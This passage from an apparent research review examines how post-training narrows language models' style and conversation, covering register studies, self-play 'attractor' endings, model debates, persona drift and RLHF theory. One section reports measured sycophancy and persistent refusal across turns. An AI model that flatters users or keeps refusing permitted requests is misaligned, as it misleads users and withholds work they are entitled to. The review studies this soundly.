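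Here v_orig1 and v_orig2 are the scores of the two parts of the human text, v_model is the score of the model's continuation, and SE is the standard error. The denominator matters because people's style also shifts within a text. In the English texts, the second part was on average 1.5 points more informational than the first. Each model's overall score is the length of the vector formed by its scores on all the dimensions.

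Most models moved English texts towards the informational end of the first dimension. They also replaced references that depend on the situation, such as "here" or "later", with more explicit ones. There was little change in how narrative the texts were. Overall scores in English ranged from about the human baseline to a little over 40, while the best model in Czech scored nearly 40. These scores are measured in standard errors, which shrink as the number of texts grows, so they make the differences look larger than they are. With 500 texts, the usual size for a collection of BE21's type, a score of 20 on one dimension would be about 0.9 standard deviations of the ordinary difference between two parts of a text.

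In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B was the model closest to people. Another base model, OpenAI's older davinci-002, did very well on explicit reference, where most post-trained models did badly. No base model worked properly in Czech, so the comparison is limited to English.

Prompts may explain some of the gap. The base models received only the text, while the instruction-tuned models were also told to continue it in the same style for at least 5,000 words. A prompt alone can have a large effect. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt from the ChatGPT website, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with a short prompt. The change was fairly uniform across genres, so the prompt shifted the model's style without narrowing its range.

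The benchmark averages over texts, so it measures shifts, but plots of individual texts give some information about narrowing. Some continuations by the instruction-tuned Llama 405B clustered at about −30 on the first dimension, far from where the base model had put them. This looks like narrowing, although the researchers describe these texts as complete failures. The chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo differs from the completion version mainly in its fiction, which seems to be further from news and academic writing. That would be the opposite of narrowing, but both versions had been through RLHF, so this doesn't compare a base model with its post-trained version.

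### The "stylistic collapse" study

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) finds no clear effect of post-training. The study counted 24 surface features, including semicolons, bullet points, headers and phrases such as "delve into". For each feature, the amplification ratio is its frequency in a model's output divided by its frequency in a large training collection, either the Pile or Dolma. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. The table shows the mean ratio in four matched pairs.

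| Pair | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 |

None of these differences was statistically significant (p > 0.25 for each), and Mahapatra concludes that post-training isn't the cause of the style. But the mean more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and a test on 24 features with such uneven ratios can easily miss a real effect.

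A few rare features also dominate the means. Olmo's instruction-tuned version used headers about 2,100 times as often as Dolma, and that ratio accounts for more than four-fifths of its mean. Headers are extremely rare in Dolma but about 800 times as common in the Pile, so the same output would have a ratio of only about 2.6 if measured against the Pile. In the one pair where the mean fell, "delve into" accounted for roughly 60% of the base model's mean.

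The study's evidence on scale is weaker than that of Reinhart and colleagues. The correlation between model size and mean ratio was 0.21 (p = 0.49), but the sample was only 13 models, some base and some post-trained, and the developers of three of them don't publish their sizes.

The prompts are a further problem because all 15 ask for essays on subjects such as remote work or climate change, while the Pile and Dolma contain many kinds of document. A person writing these essays would also use "in conclusion" more often than it appears in the average document. Mahapatra calls this mismatch "context shift" and includes it as part of the explanation. The ratios therefore measure the effect of the task as well as the model. Because the study tests only one register, it can't show whether registers became more alike.

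A separate experiment changed the pretraining objective. Mahapatra trained four versions of a small Pythia model with the loss

L = L_CE − λ · H(P)

where L_CE is the usual prediction loss and H(P) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's predictions. A larger λ rewards the model more for spreading its probability widely. At λ = 5, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.28 to 0.80, and the paper calls this the best setting. However, perplexity rose from 48 to 787, so the model had become very bad at predicting text, and much of its new variety was probably noise.

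### Whether registers become more alike

The most useful evidence on narrowing comes from *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026), in which seven instruction-tuned models wrote 600 texts in each of five registers: spoken conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and BBC news. The prompts described the situation but included none of the human text, so the models had to infer the right register.

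Models used more nominalisations than people did in nearly every combination of model and register, so the registers shifted in the same direction. They used more ordinary nouns than people did in conversation, stories and how-to articles, but fewer in academic writing. Academic writing normally has many nouns and conversation has few, so this brought the registers closer together. Part of the fall in academic writing may be due to the counting method, because Biber's scheme counts nominalisations separately from other nouns. Most models' academic texts were also more narrative than people's, and some models' stories were less narrative, which also brought those two registers closer.

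Nieth and colleagues measured variety within each register by adding up the variances of all 67 features, but they did not measure the overall distance between registers. The models' texts were generally less varied than people's in the four written registers but more varied in spoken conversation. Conversation was also one of the registers in which the models' texts were furthest from people's, so the extra variety may come from models getting the register wrong in several ways.

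*Register alignment of ChatGPT-generated academic texts* (2026), which covers only two registers, reports a similar result. ChatGPT largely reproduced the language of journal articles but had more trouble with textbooks, especially in biology. Neither study included a base model, so post-training might not be the cause.

### Chat and spoken language

The evidence so far comes from single texts, even where the text is an invented conversation. *Evaluating chatbot authenticity in simulations of spoken interaction* uses 600 five-turn dialogues in which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played a colleague or manager in a speaking exercise for English learners. The prompt specified the casual speech of young British people and limited each turn to 35 words.

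The chatbots' language was still closer to writing than to speech. Content words made up 50% of the words in informal conversation, 55% in scripts, 60% in academic prose, and 56% to 60% in the chatbots' language, depending on the version and temperature. Some of the difference from human conversation may come from the task, since the human conversations were between friends and family, while the exercises covered topics such as increasing a company's sales. The dialogues were also short, averaging 106 to 185 tokens, and Nieth and colleagues report that scores on Biber's dimensions become stable only from about 400 tokens.

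More recent models also write densely in chat. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, studied features that slow readers down, such as rare word pairs, strings of three or more nouns, and inanimate subjects with verbs like "bites". They collected coding sessions, essays, and chats of up to 12 turns between models and a simulated casual user. All nine recent models, from the Claude, GPT, GLM and Kimi families, used more rare word pairs and more of these inanimate subjects than people did.

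To check that the subject matter wasn't responsible, the researchers translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. If a feature became less common after translation, the model had chosen it over a plainer alternative. This test slightly favours the researchers' hypothesis, because machine translation tends to make any text plainer. Within the Olmo family, the effects were larger in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model, and largest in the reasoning model. The base model wrote only essays, so this comparison doesn't extend to chat. Both versions of Llama 3.1 8B changed little, so post-training doesn't always have this effect.

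The effects were larger in chat and coding than in essays. Clark and colleagues speculate that long exchanges may lead models to compress what they write. Comparing turn 2 with turn 12 of the same chats would test this better, because chats and essays differ in much more than length.

### Register within one conversation

If a user began with "I would be grateful for your advice regarding my tenancy" and 20 turns later wrote "lol ok so what do i tell him", a human adviser would probably start writing less formally too. None of these studies tests whether a model does so, or whether its base version would do it better. One obstacle is that chat turns are short, so researchers would have to pool many replies from before and after the change to get reliable scores.

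*LikeBench* (2025) includes a suitable scoring guide, which rates whether the assistant matched the user's formality and marks it down if it "fails to adapt when user shifts formality". A comparison with human advisers would also have to account for people writing differently to humans than to assistants. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that users' messages to human agents were 14.5% more polite and formal than their messages to assistants, so an assistant that mirrored its users perfectly would sound more casual than a human agent.

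Blevins found no consistent change in how closely ChatGPT follows its users' wording, but this is only indirect evidence about register, because a model can match words without matching register. ChatGPT followed users' negations especially closely (0.213, against 0.081 for users following ChatGPT), but "It is not uncommon to find this difficult" matches the negation in "i dont get it" and is much more formal.

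*Style Amnesia* (2025) tests whether spoken language models keep following an instruction to speak in a certain style, such as sadly or quickly, and reports that they can't do so consistently even for a single style. The test concerns vocal style and explicit instructions, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would detect a change in the user's register.

A conversation can also contain several registers at once. *Collaborative Storytelling and LLM* (2025) compares generated sessions of the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons with transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play it. In the transcripts, the game master, who describes the scene, used language close to that of books, while the players sounded like people talking. The generated game masters' descriptions were similar to the human ones, but the generated players' lines were less spontaneous. If this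 is typical, models may lose some of the contrast between speakers even when each line makes sense on its own.

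## Where very long conversations end up

When nobody steers a conversation between two models, it often narrows to a single pattern, such as mutual praise, exchanges of emoji or repeated goodbyes. Researchers call an ending like this an attractor, after the mathematical term for a state that a system settles into from many starting points. Most of the evidence comes from self-play. Long conversations with a scripted or simulated user are less uniform, because the user's messages can pull a model back to its default manner or away from it.

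### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The best-known attractor appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic's report on the model's behaviour and risks. Researchers connected two copies of the model, gave them an open-ended instruction such as "You have complete freedom" and let them talk for 30 turns. In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most had turned to cosmic unity, Sanskrit words, emoji or blank space that stood for silence. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one of the 200 conversations contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

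These conversations developed from a greeting to philosophy to near silence. But they were flat in that nearly all of them took the same course, and their last turns used a small set of words and symbols.

Part of the pattern may come from making the copies continue. When they could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual part began. But the pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role.

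Anthropic reports that the attractor "emerged without intentional training for such behaviors". It could still be a side effect of post-training, but the experiment included no base model for comparison.

The pattern changed in later versions. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic paired each of several models with a copy of itself for 200 conversations of 30 turns. Spiritual bliss appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended 66% of their conversations by sending each other single emoji, and copies of Opus 4.6 ended 57% that way. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the two copies were still coherent at the end but repeatedly discussed being unable to finish.

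The subjects changed too. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5% of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The conversations still lacked direction. Some pairs began by inventing a small task or question, but this structure faded within a few turns.

Another experiment found the bliss pattern in a Claude model from the 4.5 generation. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five 60-message self-play conversations with each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3 235B reached the bliss state within the first half of the conversations and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't reach it.

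Different definitions of bliss may explain the conflicting results for Sonnet 4.5. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a model judge assign stretches of conversation to one of six phases, and counted the last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression", as bliss. An exchange of single emoji could count as symbolic compression, but Anthropic treated it as a separate ending. The two groups also gave the models different instructions. Models from three other developers also reached bliss, so the pattern isn't unique to Claude.

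A model can also keep a conversation varied when its partner contributes almost nothing. In another test in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had a user repeatedly send only "hi". The model remarked on the repetition for about seven turns, then began writing fun facts, newsletters or serial stories, which it built up over 50 to 100 turns, often towards a climax at a round number. One story followed 11 animals in "Hi-topia" on a quest against a villain named "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter".

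The conversations showed a great deal of initiative, and no two stories were the same, but they followed a fairly consistent arc in which the replies eventually shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi". Anthropic describes this pattern but doesn't give a count of how many conversations followed it.

### Debates between models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates between language models on 20 subjects, including zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty. One speaker supported a position and the other opposed it. In self-play, the same model took both sides, while mixed pairs used two different models.

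The researchers turned every message into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its subject. Otherwise, debates about zoos would cluster together just because they mention animals. The remainder mostly reflects how a model argues and where it takes the argument.

Debates by different models began in the same area but moved apart, and each model tended to end in its own region. This also happened when both speakers had the neutral role of "discussant" instead of opposing roles. When the researchers repeated some debates with three random seeds, which change the random choices in sampling, the models returned to similar regions.

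To measure how separate the regions are, Ko and Geiping use a basin score:

S(A) = min_B d²(A, B) / W(A)

Here d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between the end points of model A's debates and those of model B's. The minimum is the value for the nearest other model. W(A) is the average squared distance of A's end points from their centre. Every model scored above 1, which Ko and Geiping take as evidence that the regions are separate.

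However, the score would be above 1 for almost any data. The distance d²(A, B) always equals W(A) plus the average squared distance from B's end points to A's centre, so dividing it by W(A) gives 1 plus a number that can't be negative. Two models with identical sets of end points would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

| Model in self-play | Basin score | Spread across subjects, last turn ÷ first turn |
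|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus (10 turns) | 1.84 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 |

The silhouette score is better evidence. It compares each end point's distance to others from the same model with its distance to those from the nearest other model, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score was 0.066, which is higher than chance but very low. Models have characteristic endings, but these overlap a lot from one model to another.

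The last column of the table is a more direct measure of flattening. A ratio below 1 means that a model's debates on different subjects became more alike. This happened with three models, while the other five models' debates became less alike. The ratios may overstate how much the debates diverged, because six models have exactly the same spread at the first turn. That turn was presumably the scripted opening, which would vary less than a model's own argument. Still, most of these models did not end every debate in the same way.

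Within a debate, the wording became much more repetitive. Ko and Geiping measured the overlap between consecutive turns with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order and equals 1 when the wording is identical. The overlap rose to between 0.67 and 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but only from about 0.13 to 0.2 for Grok and Claude. Vocabulary also narrowed, although the turns did not become closer in meaning, and the debates kept moving away from their opening subject.

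The two speakers also argued less as the conversations went on, even though they had been instructed to disagree. Between the first three turns and the last three, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the share of rebuttals fell from 16% to 6%. This is a clear loss of variety in how they responded to each other.

### Which model changes more

In mixed pairs, the two models usually ended closer together than they did in self-play, by 24% on average. The change ranged from 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to −1% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. To see which model moved, Ko and Geiping defined the pull on model A as

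α = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

Here s_A and s_B are the points where models A and B end in self-play on a subject, and m_A is the point where A ends when it debates B. An α of 0 means A has not moved towards B's usual ending, and an α of 1 means it has moved all the way there.

Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with an average pull of 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with 0.67. GPT-4.1 nano's figure comes only from debates with GPT-4o mini, so it is weak evidence of how GPT-4.1 nano would behave with other partners.

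Some of the pull would appear even if partners had no influence. Two runs of the same debate end in different places, and if the self-play run happened to end unusually far from the partner's region, the next run would probably end nearer to that region. The differences between models are harder to explain this way. For instance, Nemotron moved much further towards Claude Haiku than Claude Haiku did towards Nemotron.

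Models also picked up specific habits from their partners. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more with it than in self-play. In a debate about banning mobile phones, Claude Haiku repeatedly turned from the policy to the structure of the exchange. The same habit appeared in Anthropic's experiment, where half of Claude Haiku 4.5's self-play conversations were mainly about the conversation itself. A model with a strong habit can therefore make its partner's turns more like its own.

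These results are evidence that models have their own conversational habits. They don't show where the habits come from, because Ko and Geiping tested no base models. Gemini and Grok differ in pretraining data, architecture and size as well as in post-training, and any of these could make their debates end in different places. If two base models ended in the same region and their post-trained versions ended in separate ones, that would point to post-training. If the base models already ended in separate regions, post-training might have contributed little to the difference.

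### Back towards the default

In a long conversation, a model can also stop playing a character that the user asked for. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, told seven instruction-tuned models to play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. Each model then answered more than 100 user messages, in dialogues longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat.

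The researchers used two kinds of dialogue. One was an interview with the character, with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" The other was a series of ordinary requests from real users, such as a recipe for shortbread or a four-day trip to Lyon. Every model received the same user messages, regardless of how it answered.

The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and added questions from existing benchmarks, so they could ask the models the same question after 0 rounds, after 102 rounds and at points in between.

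In both kinds of dialogue, the models stayed in character less as the conversation went on. A model judge gave later replies lower scores for the character's style, knowledge of its background and staying in character, and the scores fell more with ordinary requests. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire also became less like the character's and more like those of the same model with no assigned character. Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, gave atmospheric advice on staging a massacre for a television show when asked at the start of a conversation, but refused the same request after 102 rounds.

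Conversations become less varied as a group, because eight characters that start out distinct become more alike as each approaches the model's default. The study doesn't show that post-training causes this, since a base model might also drift from a character described 100 rounds earlier. But the default the characters approach is the one the assistant models had after post-training.

### Away from the default

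*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite movement in some conversations. The researchers measured models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same questions as themselves and in 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average activation for the roles to the average for the default assistant. A reply's position along it shows how close the model is to its default.

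Other models then simulated users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the default during coding and writing tasks, but moved well away from it when the user worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI. For example, requests for a checklist kept a model near the default, while a demand to describe "what the air tastes like when the tokens run out" moved it away.

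The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. The evidence is incomplete, because the user's message also reflects the conversation so far.

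This helps to reconcile the two studies. The models in *Persistent Personas?* began far from their default, and requests for recipes and travel plans bring out the ordinary assistant. Lu and colleagues' models began at the default, and some of their users wrote messages that bring out something else. A model playing a vampire may end up sounding like a travel assistant after planning 50 holidays, while ten questions about its inner life may lead an ordinary assistant to sound like a mystic.

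But the latest message can't fully explain why characters fade, because they also faded during the interviews, where every question invited the model to stay in character. The instruction that set up the character probably loses influence as the conversation gets longer, whatever the user asks.

The axis may also be relevant to spiritual bliss. When Lu and colleagues artificially pushed the activations of Llama and Gemma far from the assistant end, both models began to write mystical, poetic prose. Self-play conversations often turned to AI consciousness, one of the subjects that moves models away from the assistant end. Spiritual bliss could therefore be a departure from the assistant character rather than an exaggeration of it. Lu and colleagues tested neither self-play nor Claude, so this remains a guess.

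The axis seems to exist in some form before post-training. When the researchers ran the same answers through the base version of Gemma 2, the roles differed along nearly the same main directions. They also pushed two base models towards the assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions then described therapists and consultants more often, and a religious purpose less often. The assistant seems to build on helpful human characters that the model learned in pretraining.

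A conversation can move away from the default without becoming more varied. If every conversation about AI drifts to the same solemn, poetic style, one uniform style has replaced another. Measuring position on a single axis doesn't show how much replies at the same position differ from each other.

### How much one turn affects the next

Conversations may settle into patterns partly because models tend to continue what they have just done. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured this tendency for three behaviours: giving a wrong answer (hallucination), refusing, and agreeing with the user (sycophancy). They built conversations of 20 alternating turns from existing question sets, ordering the questions so that each resembled the one before.

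For each behaviour, they estimated the probability that it continued from one reply to the next and the probability that its absence continued. The sum of the two is the trace:

Tr(T) = P(present | present) + P(absent | absent)

If the previous reply makes no difference, the trace is 1, however common the behaviour is. Suppose a model refuses 70% of questions at random. A refusal follows a refusal 70% of the time and an answer follows an answer 30% of the time, so the trace is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. A model that never changed its behaviour would have a trace of 2.

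The average for three open models was 1.31, and refusal persisted most. But similar questions tend to get similar responses even in separate conversations. A model that refuses to help someone pick a lock will probably refuse the next question about picking locks too, whether or not both questions are in the same conversation.

Simhi and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered the same question after different earlier replies. Adding the two probabilities they report for each question set gives much smaller effects in most cases.

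| Behaviour and question set | Similar questions, three models | Same question, Llama only |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user is right | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong | 1.14 | 1.13 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the second covers one model and only questions that it answered sometimes one way and sometimes the other. Even so, they suggest that much of the apparent persistence of refusals came from the order of the questions. When the researchers shuffled the questions so that the subject kept changing, most of the persistence disappeared, as one would expect if similar questions had caused it. But changing the subject might also weaken the influence of earlier replies, so the test doesn't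 separate the two explanations.

The paper's title refers to a "geometric trap". Simhi and colleagues measured the angle between a model's average internal state when a behaviour was present and when it was absent. Behaviours with larger angles persisted more (a correlation of 0.78), and refusal had the largest angles. But when the researchers shuffled the questions, most of the persistence disappeared while the angles stayed about the same. A large angle is therefore not enough to keep a model in its current behaviour.

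The influence of earlier replies also faded quickly, with the strongest effect from the previous reply and smaller effects from those two and three turns back. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had traces between 0.99 and 1.40 on the sets of similar questions for hallucination and sycophancy, roughly the same as the open models. All five models were post-trained, and none of the three behaviours measures style or topic. The study is therefore evidence of a modest tendency to repeat the last turn's behaviour, at least in Llama, but it doesn't show that post-training causes it.

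### Repetition in base models

Base models have a well-known version of the same problem. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman and colleagues studied long continuations by OpenAI's base model GPT-2. When they searched for the most probable continuation, the model often repeated the same sentence endlessly. Each repetition made the next one more probable, because the model had learned that text tends to continue its patterns. When they sampled from all possible tokens, the text stopped repeating but became incoherent, because the model occasionally picked an unlikely word and then continued from it. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%.

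Conversations between base models can also end in repetition. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, the base versions of Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B fell into repeating short phrases, so assistant training can't have been the cause.

Repetition also appears when a model works on its own output without any conversation. Ko and Geiping cite work by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which a model paraphrased a text, then paraphrased the paraphrase, and so on. The results soon alternated between two versions.

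The tendency to fall into loops therefore seems to come at least partly from next-token prediction. The content of the loops is more likely to depend on post-training. Base models repeat a stray phrase, while assistants exchange thanks, emoji and goodbyes. The most common ending also changed from one generation of Claude to the next, but developers may have changed pretraining too, so this is only suggestive evidence for the role of post-training.

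Post-training could make loops either more or less likely. GPT-2 looped when it always followed the most probable path. Post-training concentrates probability on fewer tokens, so an assistant at ordinary settings may behave rather like a base model at a low temperature. But developers also train on examples and preferences that discourage repetition, and fine-tuning made the small Pythia models much less repetitive. The self-play experiments with Claude and the debates can't show which effect is larger, because they included only post-trained models.

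A fair test would have a base model and its post-trained version each talk to a copy of itself, with the same opening, the same length limits and several temperatures. The researchers would have to stop the base model from writing the other speaker's lines. They would also have to count incoherent endings separately from repetitive ones, because otherwise they could mistake the base model's incoherence for variety.

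## Which parts of post-training reduce variation

Instruction tuning and preference optimisation both reduce variation in most of the models that researchers have measured after each stage of training. The size of each reduction depends on the training data and the task. Most of the evidence comes from single responses to single prompts. There is less evidence from dialogue, and it mainly concerns how often models ask questions or hedge.

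### How preference optimisation sharpens a distribution

RLHF adjusts a model π to earn a high reward r while staying close to π_ref, the model before this stage. For one prompt, it maximises the following sum over all possible responses y:

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

The best solution has a simple form. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and let π*(y) be π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) divided by Z. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

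β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL term is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Training therefore multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. DPO aims at the same solution.

Suppose a model gives advice half the time, asks a question 30% of the time and changes the subject 20% of the time. Raters assign a reward of 1 to advice and 0 to the other moves, and β is 0.5. The factor exp(reward/β) is then exp(2), or about 7.39, for advice and 1 for the other moves.

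| Move | Before | Before × factor | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.50 | 3.69 | 0.88 |
| Ask | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Change the subject | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

If turns are independent, the probability of ten advising turns in a row rises from 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001, to 0.88¹⁰, about 0.28. A moderate preference at each turn can thus make a monotonous conversation nearly 300 times as likely. Real turns aren't independent, so such runs would be more common if the model tends to repeat its last move, or less common if its raters marked down repeated advice.

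The result depends on β and on what raters like. The probability of advising rises only to 0.73 when β is 1, but exceeds 0.999 when β is 0.1. If all three moves earn the same reward, their probabilities don't change. With β back at 0.5, a reward of 0.25 for changing the subject and 0 for the other moves makes the mix more even than before (0.44 advising, 0.27 asking and 0.29 changing the subject). The objective narrows a model only when the rewards strongly favour some responses, or favour those that are already common.

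### Raters' preference for familiar text

Raters may favour common responses even when they have no reason to. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, point to psychological research showing that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call the resulting tendency in ratings typicality bias, and they model the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

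Here r_true is how well response y does the task set by prompt x. The log probability under the base model stands for how typical the response is, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise. Putting this reward into the solution above gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which exaggerates the differences between likely and unlikely responses. Suppose the three moves are equally useful and α equals β, so that γ is 2. Squaring the original probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and scaling them to add up to 1 raises advising from 0.50 to 0.66. Changing the subject falls from 0.20 to 0.11, even though it is just as useful as advising.

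To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses in which both responses answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and found that the more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with probabilities from GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

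This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but familiarity may not be the reason. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more probable. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response, so they can't predict how much a particular model will sharpen.

Typicality bias in preference data also can't account for losses that occur before preference optimisation begins. Zhang and colleagues had each stage of Tülu 3 70B continue poems, and measured diversity as the average distance in meaning between continuations. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Instruction tuning therefore removed more than half of the diversity without training on comparisons between responses, although people may still choose familiar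 demonstrations for it. Typicality bias would predict a further loss from DPO, which removed about half of what remained.

### Narrow demonstrations

Instruction tuning can reduce variation in a model's replies even without a reward signal. If nine out of ten replies in the demonstrations give advice, a model that learns them perfectly will give advice just as often.

Karouzos and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that the choice of demonstrations matters. They followed three training routes for Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, with 16 responses to each prompt, and measured how much the responses differed in meaning on average. All of this evidence comes from single responses rather than long conversations.

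The first route, Think, produces a model that reasons before it answers. Its instruction tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. This stage removed 62% of the base model's diversity. The second route, Instruct, used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three GPT models. After its instruction tuning, diversity was 38% below the base model's.

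The developers tuned Instruct from the already tuned Think model, not from the base model, which complicates the comparison. Diversity fell to 38% of the base level after the first round of tuning, then rose to 62% after a second round with different data. This is strong evidence that instruction tuning doesn't always make a model less varied. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the broader range of sources. That is plausible, but the new data also left out the reasoning steps and added examples of calling software tools.

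The benefit of broader data to the Instruct model didn't last, because DPO removed another 23 points from it but only 4 from Think. The two models ended at 34% and 38% of the base level. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little to remove from Think because its preferred and rejected responses were already similar.

Most of the lost variety was in meaning. In Think's stories, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A model judge still chose the post-trained models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

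For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much of the loss of variation remained when they counted only correct responses. It was 83% for instructions about format, 57% to 64% for maths, 38% for one set of programming problems and less than 10% for another. Removing mistakes therefore explains nearly all the loss on the last set of problems but little of it on format instructions. Conversation has no correct answers to filter by, so researchers can't measure the effect of removing mistakes there.

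### Rewards for one response at a time

Each reward is for a single response, so it can't reflect what the model said to other users or how the rest of the conversation will go. A rater choosing between a response that gives advice and one that asks a question may reasonably choose the advice every time. Those choices make the model likely to give advice ten times in a row, which the rater never sees.

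A rater who sees a model answer "97" to a request for a random number can't tell whether it would say 97 every time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose uniformly among options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, one option was more than a million times as likely as another, a gap of over 14 nats. The paper traces this behaviour to post-training for instruction following. It doesn't show that single-response rewards are the cause, because supervised training can have the same effect.

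*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a similar failure in dialogue. One of its baselines is a model trained by reinforcement learning to ask users about their preferences. Eight users with different preferences, including a violin maker, a doctor and a student, gave the model the same medical reasoning task. It asked all eight about hands-on verification, then storytelling, then error prevention, regardless of their answers.

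Each of those conversations varied somewhat from turn to turn because the three questions covered different subjects. But the model didn't adapt to the user, so all eight conversations took the same course. The example covers only one task. It also has no comparison with the model before reinforcement learning, so the model may already have behaved this way. To test the effect of single-turn rewards directly, researchers could train two copies of a model, one on rewards for separate replies and one on rewards for whole conversations, and compare how much their turns vary.

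### Chat formats

A fixed chat format can reduce variety without any change to the model's weights. *The Price of Format* shows this by comparing the usual chat template with a simpler prompt that steers the model towards the task. The template probably has this effect because its markers appeared in every post-training example, so they bring out the behaviour learned there. The study measures single utterances and leaves variation over a longer discourse to future work.

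Formatting doesn't explain the whole loss. Karouzos and colleagues tested one part of the format by making the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 32 points, but diversity stayed about the same at every stage of training, apart from small increases on stories and on instructions about format. They conclude that the loss is in the weights. But they kept the rest of the chat template, which could still account for some of the loss. In Shapira and colleagues' study of human decisions, base models kept their advantage even when both models in a pair got the template.

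### The early dispute over RLHF

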